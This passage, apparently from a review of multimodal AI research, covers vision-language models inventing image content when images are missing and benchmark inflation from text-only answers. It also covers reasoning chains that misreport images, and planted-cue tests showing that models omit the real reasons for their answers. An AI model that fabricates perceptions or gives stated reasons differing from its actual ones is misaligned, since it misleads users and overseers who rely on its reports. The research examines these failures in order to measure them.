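| Response | Number | Mirage on Phantom-0? | Attempted answer? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No photo came through." | 40 | No | No | No |
| "No photo came through, but I'd guess a man." | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| "It looks like a man, but I'm not sure." | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
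| "A man is sitting there." | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Rate** | | **40%** | **60%** | **50%** |

The same behaviour produces rates of 40%, 60% and 50%. OpenAI's definition of deception could give another figure, because it depends partly on whether the answer matches the model's reasoning. Anthropic's audit score is not a percentage of answers.

How the image goes missing also matters. In the training experiments described above, Ahmed and colleagues supplied a blank image or one from another question, so their models had visual tokens to process, while a model in Phantom-0 has none. Anthropic's prompts about missing context include absent attachments, unfilled placeholders and references to conversations that never happened, so a model's rate depends on how many of each are included.

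Even scores from two of the same company's cards may not be comparable. OpenAI cautions that safety scores from earlier cards should generally not be compared directly with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Outsiders often lack the details needed to adjust for these changes. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. They were discussing a different test, but a missing-image rate is just as hard to interpret without the prompts and the scoring rule.

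Phantom-0 avoids some of these problems because it tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same questions with the same judge, but its published results are for models from late 2025. A developer who needs a current figure can remove the images from a sample of real requests and see how the model responds. It helps to run the sample twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an explicit option to report that the image is missing. A large difference would suggest that the instructions are part of the problem.

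## Correct answers given without the image

Fabrication is easy to miss when the answer happens to be right. Suppose an exam question describes a smoker with a fever and a cough and asks what his chest X-ray shows. A model that never received the X-ray can describe a cloudy patch in the right lung and answer "pneumonia". If that matches the answer key, the model gets full marks even though it made up the cloudy patch.

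### The mirage score

To measure how far this can inflate benchmark results, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with the images and again without them, leaving the prompt unchanged. They defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is about 71%.

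GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages by benchmark ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. Their own counts contain exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added more than the text alone had achieved. (The counts come from a later part of the paper and may belong to a different run.)

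The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 75% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%. If every MicroVQA question has five options, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and subtracting that 20% from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its score from 71% to 57%. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the researchers checked. They suspect that models learn a dataset's patterns, and some of its test questions, during training.

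Other tests have found a similar effect, but its size varies widely. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) had already reported that GPT-5 scored 80.9% on cases from the New England Journal of Medicine with images and 67.6% without. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. GPT-5 scored 79.7% with the images and 56.8% without, which gives the same mirage score of 71%. Removing the images lowered the average score of six proprietary models by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and by 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. The physicians' questions usually describe the patient in enough detail to suggest the answer, while nearly all the illustrated questions for public health nurses depend on a chart or table whose contents the text doesn't repeat.

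A model can also get a high mirage score because it reads images badly and so gains nothing from them. Hulu-Med 14B, a medical model in the same study, scored 33.4% with images and 34.4% without, which gives a mirage score of 103%.

On some benchmarks, models do much worse without the images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that accuracy on its multiple-choice questions fell to the 25% expected from guessing when the CT and MRI scans were removed. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations, including the patients' images raised leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some scores.

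### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

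The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options, and in which answers tend to be right. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

The result does not show that the other models used the same patterns. Neither they nor the radiologists had special training on 100,000 ReXVQA questions. A model with that training may outscore them, but its score is weak evidence of how they reached their answers.

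### Omitting the image and asking for a guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model, giving GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks both ways. The guessing prompt said that the image "has been removed" and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reason.

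Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told it was guessing than when the image was left out without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

The researchers' explanation is that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but otherwise behaves as though it had an image. In describing that image, it would pick up associations that cautious reasoning misses. If so, audits that tell the model the image is missing will underestimate how many questions it can answer without one. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), for instance, uses a text-only prompt with the line "No image is available."

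Ahmed and colleagues offer an account that needs only one way of working. Training never covers missing images, so they suppose that a model fills the gap by averaging over the images it would expect to accompany the question:

*p*(answer | question, no image) = Σ *p*(answer | question, image) × *p̂*(image | question),

where the sum runs over possible images and *p̂* is the model's estimate of how likely each one is. If those estimates were accurate, the average would equal *p*(answer | question), the best prediction anyone could make from the text. A model that behaved as if it had an image would then simply be guessing well, and an instruction to guess could make it worse by moving it away from what it had practised.

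The extra instruction may also have changed the model's answering habits. Some models fall back on a favourite answer when they lack the information they need. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, hid the questions and showed only the options. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of items and scored 29%, because A was correct for 29% of them. A new prompt can change such a habit, and therefore the score, without affecting which clues the model uses.

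The guessing prompt, unlike the ordinary one, also included a request for a reason, and the comparison covers only one model. Asking for a reason in both conditions and shuffling the options would help separate these explanations.

### Mirage Probes: one failure or two?

Ben-Levi and colleagues use the probes described earlier to distinguish textual biases from spurious images, the false visual content that a model may build internally.

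They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, then ran every version with and without its image. They labelled a response mirage-like if it barely changed when the image was removed, and non-mirage-like if the model declined to answer or was unsure without the image. They set ambiguous cases aside. When versions of the same question produced both kinds of response, they kept one of each as a pair. The two versions in a pair share an image and ask almost the same question, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic.

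The main results cover Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B on three benchmarks. A third model, GLM-4.6-flash, and a fourth benchmark, MicroVQA, produced too few non-mirage-like responses to use. Small neural networks were little better as probes than linear classifiers. After training on the pairs, a classifier that read only the words of the responses was right 45–67% of the time. Most probes beat it, but contrary to the paper's claim, at least one did not. That probe, of Ovis, scored 63% against the text classifier's 67%.

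Probes that used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image reached 97%. This result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image.

The case for two failures starts from the probes' better results on radiology questions, which come from a benchmark called VQA-RAD. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples there needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert medical questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question's text helps a model, with what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

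PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

The measure averaged 1.20 for Ovis on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Because the last value is negative, the researchers doubt that text alone explains the radiology mirages.

One of the researchers' own checks gives little support to the idea that two mechanisms were confusing the probes. If they were, training the probes on only the questions that need an image, or only those that don't, should have made them more accurate, but it didn't. The researchers conclude that people and models differ over which questions need an image.

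The labels are a deeper problem because a model that repeats its answer after receiving the image may have ignored it, or may have found that the image confirmed what the text suggested. If the smoker's X-ray does show pneumonia, a model that examined it carefully would give the same answer as it did without the image. The abstract says that cleaning up the text of questions "cannot reach" mirages based on spurious images, but the limitations section calls the two-failure account a hypothesis. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the study tested no remedy.

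### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks by removing the questions that models can answer without images. Their method, B-Clean, works like this:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
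4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, without the optional step. Each model's cells show its accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
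| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the last two benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that answers not based on images had inflated the original rankings. The new gaps are too small to show which model is better. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about five questions. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead there is a larger change.

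### How much of the cleaning is luck?

A model that guesses at random among five options gets a question wrong with probability 0.8, so three such models all get it wrong with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. B-Clean would therefore remove about 49% of a benchmark through chance alone, and it would remove more if more models took part.

Removing every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, so luck is not the whole explanation. But the models' correct answers overlapped only slightly more than they would have if they were statistically independent: 23% of the questions remained, compared with 21% expected under independence. A fixed set of questions with obvious clues would have produced more overlap. The overlap was greater on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, where 26% and 25% of the questions remained, compared with an expected 18%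 and 15%.

Other filters are less affected by lucky guesses. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tests reading-comprehension questions with the passage deleted and drops a question only if two of three models answer it correctly. This removed 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% expected from guessing. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes an item only if the models' average score without the image is at least two-thirds.

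Cleaning can also lower a model's score without any change in how it uses images. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image in 50 of 100 five-option questions, and on the rest makes the same guess it would make without the image, which is right a fifth of the time. With images it scores 60%. Without them it guesses 20 answers correctly, including ten it could have read from the image, and B-Clean removes those 20 questions. Of the 80 left, the model answers 40 correctly from the image and gets the other 40 wrong, because B-Clean has removed every question it guessed correctly, so its score falls to 50%.

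In this example, the score drops only because lucky guesses are removed, which is arguably an improvement. On real benchmarks, cleaning can lower scores by more than that. Many medical questions require both knowledge and the image, and B-Clean removes those that a model answered correctly from knowledge alone. A larger share of the remaining questions are therefore ones the model would get wrong even if it saw the image perfectly. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing on five-option questions, though the shortfall is only about 11 questions and could be chance. Even so, 15.4% is not an estimate of how much GPT-5.1 sees, because the questions were selected partly because GPT-5.1 answered them incorrectly without the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that were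 not used in the cleaning.

A benchmark filtered against current models may still contain many clues that later models can use. In the study of legal tests, the researchers filtered items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the questions hidden, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the remaining items right. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also screens its questions with models, but the paper does not name them and acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is unknown.

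### Does the model look when it has the image?

It is tempting to conclude from high scores without images that models don't look at images at all. The argument would go like this:

1. A model answers a question correctly without the image.
2. The text must therefore contain enough information to answer it.
3. Given the image, the model still answers from the text.
4. So the model does not look at the image.

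A model can answer correctly without the image by luck or because it favours one answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a text-only medical model yes-or-no questions about X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a set where every finding asked about was present, because it nearly always said "yes". On a set with similar numbers of "yes" and "no" answers it scored 46.4%, so the text had given it no information about the individual patients.

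Still, many correct answers without images are more than luck. On the Japanese exams, GPT-5 declined to answer 11% of the questions when the images were removed. When told to guess on those questions, it got about 25% right, which is close to chance. Its overall accuracy without images was 56.8%, so the text evidently helped with many of the questions it had been willing to answer.

The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. A model that can answer from the text may still use the image, just as someone who knows a shop's opening hours may still read the sign on the door. To find out which source decides the answer, a researcher has to make the text and the image disagree, as the paired images described earlier do.

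Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. The correct answer stayed the same for some replacements and reversed for others. The table covers only questions that asked whether a finding was present and that the model had answered correctly with the original X-ray.

| Model | Answer kept with no X-ray | Answer changed, same-answer swap | Answer changed, opposite-answer swap |
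|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Qwen3-VL kept nearly two-thirds of its correct answers when the X-ray was removed, but changed almost half of them when the X-ray was swapped for one that called for the opposite answer. These groups overlap, so for at least 13% of its correct answers, the model could answer without the image but still followed the image when it had one. Mistral changed its answers about as often whether or not the swap changed the correct answer, so its answers showed no sign of following the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, and the swaps, rather than its correct answers without the image, establish that it doesn't use the image.

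Correct answers to some questions without the image also don't show that a model never uses images. GPT-5 answered 26.6% of the illustrated Japanese questions correctly only with the image, and 3.7% correctly only without it. A model that never used images could not produce such a large difference.

Asadi and colleagues claim that benchmark accuracy often can't show whether a model uses images, and the X-ray results support this. The text-only medical model scored 55.3% over all the questions, ahead of two models that had the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

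Swapping images can show that a model used the image but not which part it used, because X-rays with opposite answers may also differ in other ways, such as a visible tube or a second illness. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as the evidence. This changed only 17.5–33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models whose answers had changed to match the swapped images. A low figure need not mean that a model used the wrong part of the image. Two radiologists who took the same test on a smaller set changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers, because the rest of the X-ray often contained enough evidence.

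## Reasoning steps that misreport the image

A model that has the image can also reach the right answer for a wrong reason, and its chain of thought may reveal this. Suppose a user shows a model the photo of the empty bench and asks who is sitting there. Here are two chains the model might write:

| | Chain ending in "Nobody" | Chain ending in "A man" |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A bicycle is parked beside the bench. (true) | A bicycle is parked beside the bench. (true) |
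| Step 2 | Its rider is standing behind the bench. (false) | The seat is empty. (true) |
| Step 3 | The rider isn't sitting, so the seat is free. (inference) | Someone rode here, so the rider must be on the bench. (inference) |

The chain that invents a rider would pass a test of final answers but fail a test of visual faithfulness, and the other chain would do the reverse.

### The Unfaithful Perception Rate

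As mentioned earlier, Uppaal and colleagues have a judge model separate a chain's perception steps from its reasoning steps and check only the former against the image. Before it starts, the judge writes a detailed description of the image. The score is

UPR = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps,

counted over a whole dataset. In the example, the Unfaithful Perception Rate is 1/2 for the chain with the invented rider, 0 for the other chain, and 1/4 for the two together. As with CHAIR, a model can improve its score by adding easy, correct statements. Two more true sentences about the bicycle would halve the rate of the chain with the invented rider.

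The researchers tested four reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge:

| Model | Benchmark | UPR | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 30.7% |

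On MMVP, the most accurate of the four models had the highest UPR and the least accurate had the lowest, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 300 of ThinkLite-VL's chains by hand. The chains averaged 5.7 steps, of which a little over three were perception steps and 0.6 were unfaithful. The judge's counts correlated with theirs at 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful ones. On science questions, the correlation for unfaithful steps was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the researchers consider acceptable. The check compares only the number of flagged steps in each chain, so a judge that flagged the wrong step could still match the human counts.

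They also tried to correct the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for the first unfaithful step, and the answering model had up to three attempts to rewrite it before continuing. ThinkLite-VL's UPR on HallusionBench fell from 22.0% to 7.9%, and its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%. The fall in UPR partly reflects the set-up, because the two Claude models agreed almost perfectly about which steps were unfaithful. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge. But OpenVLThinker's accuracy on MMVP fell by three points, and 40% of the flagged steps still failed after three attempts. When ThinkLite-VL had to find its own errors on MMVP, its UPR fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%.

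### FaithEvi: a score for each step and each chain

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, replace the single judge with several smaller models. Their method, FaithEvi, uses a language model to list the objects that each step mentions. A classifier trained on POPE's labels estimates the probability *p* that an object is in the image, and an object detector tries to locate it, with confidence *g*. FaithEvi combines them as

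*c* = 0.7*p* + 0.3*g*.

An object scores 0 if *c* is below 0.4, 1 if *c* is above 0.6, and *c* otherwise. A step's score is the average of its objects' scores, and a chain's score is the average of its steps' scores, excluding introductory and concluding phrases.

Suppose the bench and the bicycle both score 1, while the invented rider has *p* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.3. Then *c* is 0.23 and the rider scores 0. The sentence "Its rider is standing behind the bench" scores 0.5 because the bench is real, and the chain scores 0.75 if its last step counts as a conclusion. UPR would count the whole sentence as unfaithful.

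FaithEvi checks only whether objects exist. If an image contains a bicycle and a bench, the false statement "The bicycle is lying on the bench" would therefore get a perfect score, although a judge computing UPR should reject it. The formula also can't distinguish "a car is visible" from "no car is visible". If the language model lists "car" for both, a correct statement that no car is visible gets a low score.

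With ordinary step-by-step prompts, the average chain scores were 48.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 46.6% for InternVL3-8B and 45.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. These scores seem far worse than the UPR results, which imply that 78–93% of perception steps are faithful. The models and questions differ, but the scoring probably also contributes to the gap, since FaithEvi lowers a chain's score whenever its detectors miss a real object. Twenty-five people confirmed that the language model lists objects accurately, but the researchers did not run a large human check of the step and chain scores. Until someone does, FaithEvi is more useful for comparing chains than for estimating how many of their steps are false.

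Li, Xu and colleagues also built a system that rewrites low-scoring steps, which raised the three averages to 52–59%. We would expect some rise because the system uses FaithEvi's own signals to select the steps it rewrites.

### SPD-Faith Bench: finding what changed

A model can describe a bicycle plausibly from its language prior. The prior is much less help in finding the difference between two nearly identical photos, because general knowledge about bicycles doesn't suggest that this one changed colour. Lv and colleagues use this task in SPD-Faith Bench. They made 3,000 pairs by recolouring, removing or moving objects in COCO photos, and people then checked the pairs. Of these, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five.

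For pairs with one difference, they asked each model separately whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. These are the contradiction rates for three of the 12 models:

| Model | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |

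Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard pairs as the same. It contradicted itself less often on the hard pairs because it consistently missed the difference.

For image pairs with several differences, the model first counts them. The next prompt states that count as fact and asks the model to find that many. Difference Reasoning Faithfulness (DRF) is the share of the differences it describes that match real ones, as judged by GPT-4o. GLM-4.5V scored highest at 58.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.4%, and MiniCPM-V-2.6 scored lowest at 23.4%. The prompt probably causes some of the errors, because a model that counted four differences where there were two is told that there are four and may invent two more.

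Lv and colleagues describe two failure modes. In *perceptual blindness*, the model puts little attention on the changed part of the image and guesses. In *perception-reasoning dissociation*, it attends to the right part but describes the change wrongly, for example by reporting that a recoloured bicycle has moved.

As evidence of dissociation, they point to GLM-4.5V's 92.5% on a measure called Difference Sensitivity (DS), far above its DRF of 58.3%. MiniCPM-V-2.6, with a DS of 31.2%, looks more like a case of blindness. If a pair has *m* differences and the model counts *n*, the paper's formula is

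DS = max(0, 1 − |*n* − *m*| / *m*).

A model that reports three differences when there are four thus scores 0.75, even if it can't identify any of them. The published numbers also appear inconsistent. An exact count always gets a DS of 1, so a model's average DS should be at least as high as its share of exact counts, but it is lower for five of the 12 models. The gap between DS and DRF is therefore weak evidence that a model saw a change and then misreported it.

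Attention maps, which the researchers use to illustrate both modes, can show where a model attended but not what it recognised there. Zhang (2026) provides better evidence of dissociation in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*. Zhang asked models spatial questions, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In three open models, a probe of the internal activations recovered the true order with 88–93% balanced accuracy among cases where the models had written the same claim. The correct information was still present when a model wrote a false sentence, although the model may not have been able to use it. Pushing the activations towards the correct order did not improve accuracy overall.

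Zhang also examined the chains behind 3,014 answers that seven open models got right without reasoning and wrong with it. The chain's last statement about position was false in 57% of these cases. In another 24%, it was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion, and in the rest the chain stated no spatial relation. Wrong conclusions were most common when the question reversed the wording of the statement, as in "Is K behind F?" after the model had correctly written that F was in front of K. Models answered such questions wrongly 29.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated the statement.

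### Does longer reasoning make models see worse?

Longer reasoning chains might do more harm than good if each step can introduce an error. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. This comparison can't isolate the effect of chain length, because the models were also trained differently.

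The researchers therefore varied the length of reasoning within the same model by capping the number of tokens, adding "Wait" to make the model continue, or adjusting its internal activations. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. It peaked with short or moderate chains on perception questions, and with longer ones on problems that needed more reasoning. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both.

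To summarise this trade-off, Liu and colleagues introduced RH-AUC and a benchmark of 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions, RH-Bench. For each length, they measure reasoning accuracy *R* and perception accuracy *H*, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and sort the results by *R*. RH-AUC is the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (*R*ᵢ₊₁ − *R*ᵢ) × (*H*ᵢ₊₁ + *H*ᵢ) / 2.

Here is an invented example:

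| Chain length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | Rescaled *R* | Rescaled *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 46% | 58% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Long | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The area would be 0.5 if perception fell in a straight line as reasoning improved, so this model keeps most of its perception accuracy while gaining most of the benefit of reasoning.

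The nine models tested had RH-AUC scores between 0.46 and 0.63, and those trained only with reinforcement learning did better on average than those that first learned from worked examples. But RH-AUC is a poor guide to how good a model is, so it should be read alongside the accuracies it summarises. ThinkLite-VL-7B was right on 63.3% of the perception questions and 50.4% of the reasoning questions, and scored 0.52. Ocean-R1-3B was worse on both, with 52.8% and 45.6%, yet scored 0.53.

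#### Fading attention

A common explanation for the harm is that the model gradually stops using the image. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports that the share of attention on visual tokens declines during a reasoning chain, though more slowly after training aimed at this problem. In an analysis summarised in *GeoReason* (2026), removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard mathematics questions only from 43.1% to 40.9%. The model may have stopped using the image by then, or it may already have written down everything it needed from it.

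In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), chain length predicted hallucination fairly well (AUROC 0.776), but harder images may cause both long chains and errors. *Don't Blink* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between chain length and attention to the image. Attention also kept some predictive value when the analysis included length, so length is not the whole explanation.

*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models fail more from poorly focused attention than from misperceiving the image. The researchers asked seven models questions about text in photos. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy and spread attention away from the relevant region, but most of the failed reasoning chains still described the image largely correctly. The researchers measured attention from the last token of the question, before the model had written any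 reasoning, so their result shows an effect of asking for reasoning but not how attention changes as the chain gets longer.

*HopChain* (2026) found that perception errors were the largest group of failures in long chains, which seems to contradict Peng and colleagues. The difference may come from the tasks, since reading a sign requires one look at the right place, while a long problem requires the model to check the image repeatedly.

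#### Following the text

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the text a model has already written is a bigger problem than its fading attention to the image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about an image, then replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the new image from the start, but only 34.1% after the swap. The swap lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B by 48.3 points in the thinking version and 17.9 points in the non-thinking version.

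When a user sent the 235B model a separate message asking it to look again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The earlier reasoning was still there, so its length had not prevented the model from using the image. A sentence about checking the image therefore appears to be weak evidence that the model checked it. The test is unusual, though, because images don't normally change while a model is thinking, and it is usually reasonable for a model to trust what it has already written.

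Zhang's study avoids part of this problem. For eight open models, replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length kept accuracy within 2.3 points of answering directly. Real reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of the eight, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and showing the image again afterwards recovered at most 0.8 points, so the harm came from what the models wrote. On left-or-right questions about ordinary photos, seven of these models wrote 125 false statements about position, and in those cases they never used the image to correct the answer. These questions used the original images, so following the text was a mistake. The reasoning chains were at most 512 tokens long, so the study doesn't rule out forgetting in much longer ones.

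Written reasoning can also improve accuracy. Many of the open models tended to pick the lower of two shapes as the closer one. Reasoning weakened this tendency, which raised accuracy when the lower shape was not closer. On 767 questions from existing benchmarks, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and no model showed a clear change overall. The earlier finding that thinking slightly improved counting in altered images is consistent with these mixed results.

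Reasoning did not significantly harm the frontier models in Zhang's tests. On a hard set of overlapping shapes, Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.7% without written reasoning and 96.9% with it, GPT-6 Astra 91.3% and 93.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 85.2% and 84.7%. When Zhang replaced the image with one that contradicted their written reasoning, these three models tended to answer based on the new image. Three other closed models, which Zhang ran with their built-in reasoning turned off, answered based on their text, as the open models did.

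Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something false, but it doesn't necessarily make the model perceive the image less accurately. The damage depends on whether the model checks the image again before answering. The clearest evidence of harm comes from open models, and those results shouldn't be applied to the best closed models without new tests.

### An accurate chain may not explain the answer

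Suppose a model writes "A bicycle is parked beside the bench. The seat is empty" and answers "Nobody". Its UPR is 0, and FaithEvi should give it a high score. But the model may have seen many trick questions about empty benches in training and settled on "Nobody" as soon as it read the question. In that case, the description would be true, but the model wouldn't have used it to reach the answer.

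Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Li, Xu and colleagues hypothesise that reasoning chains that describe the image correctly also tend to reflect how the model reached its answer, but they don't measure this and state that one does not guarantee the other.

Showing the model a photo with a woman on the bench would help test whether its description produces its answer. If it wrote "A woman is on the seat" but still answered "Nobody", the description could not have produced the answer. If both changed, the description might have produced the answer, or the image might have changed each separately.

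Editing the chain can help separate those possibilities. Zhang replaced the first statement about which shape was in front with a true one and let the model continue. In five of six open models, accuracy was then 14 to 35 points higher than with direct answers, so the text clearly influenced their answers. It may not have been the only influence, and the sixth model did worse after the correction.

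Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the frontier models that went back to the image, are harder to interpret because they reasoned further after the written chain, as they gave their answers. This protects their answers from false statements in the chain, but it also means a reader can't assume the chain determined the answer.

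## Stated reasons that differ from the real ones

A model can describe a photo accurately and still misreport why it gave its answer. Nobody can directly observe the process behind an answer, so researchers rely on indirect tests of causal faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. One common test gives the model a known reason to choose an answer, then checks whether that reason appears in the chain of thought.

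### The planted-cue test

With the photo of the empty bench, a researcher could run the test like this:

1. Ask "Who is sitting on the bench? (A) Nobody (B) A man" and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to the other answer, such as "I think the answer is B."
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the chain gives the cue as a reason.

Suppose the model answers A without the cue. With the cue, it writes "A man is resting on the left side of the bench" and answers B. That chain fails the test. If the answer stays at A, the test can't show whether the chain is faithful. A model may also change its answer by chance, so researchers need many questions to show that a cue has an effect.

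Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) developed this test for text-only models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported similar omissions in models trained to reason. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) adapted the test to three vision-language models.

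### Text cues and image cues

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared cues in the text with cues in the image. They gave 12 vision-language models 100 questions from a benchmark called CV-Bench. Each question asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, and coloured boxes mark the objects. The image cues correspond loosely to the text cues:

| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
|---|---|
| "Hint: According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written over the image |
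| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | The left-right positions of the two objects |

Every question has one version in which the cue points to the right answer and one in which it points to the wrong answer. The effect of a cue is the

accuracy gap = accuracy with helpful cues − accuracy with misleading cues.

Suppose a model gets 85 of the 100 questions right with helpful cues and 60 right with misleading ones, a gap of 25 points. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers count the questions the model gets right only with the helpful cue (*a*) and those it gets right only with the misleading cue (*b*), then calculate (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30 and *b* is 5, the result is about 17.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

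For cues with a significant gap, GPT-4.1 read the chains and sorted them into three classes:

- **Relied:** the chain gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer.
- **Discarded:** the chain mentions the cue but treats it as irrelevant.
- **Unmentioned:** the chain never refers to the cue.

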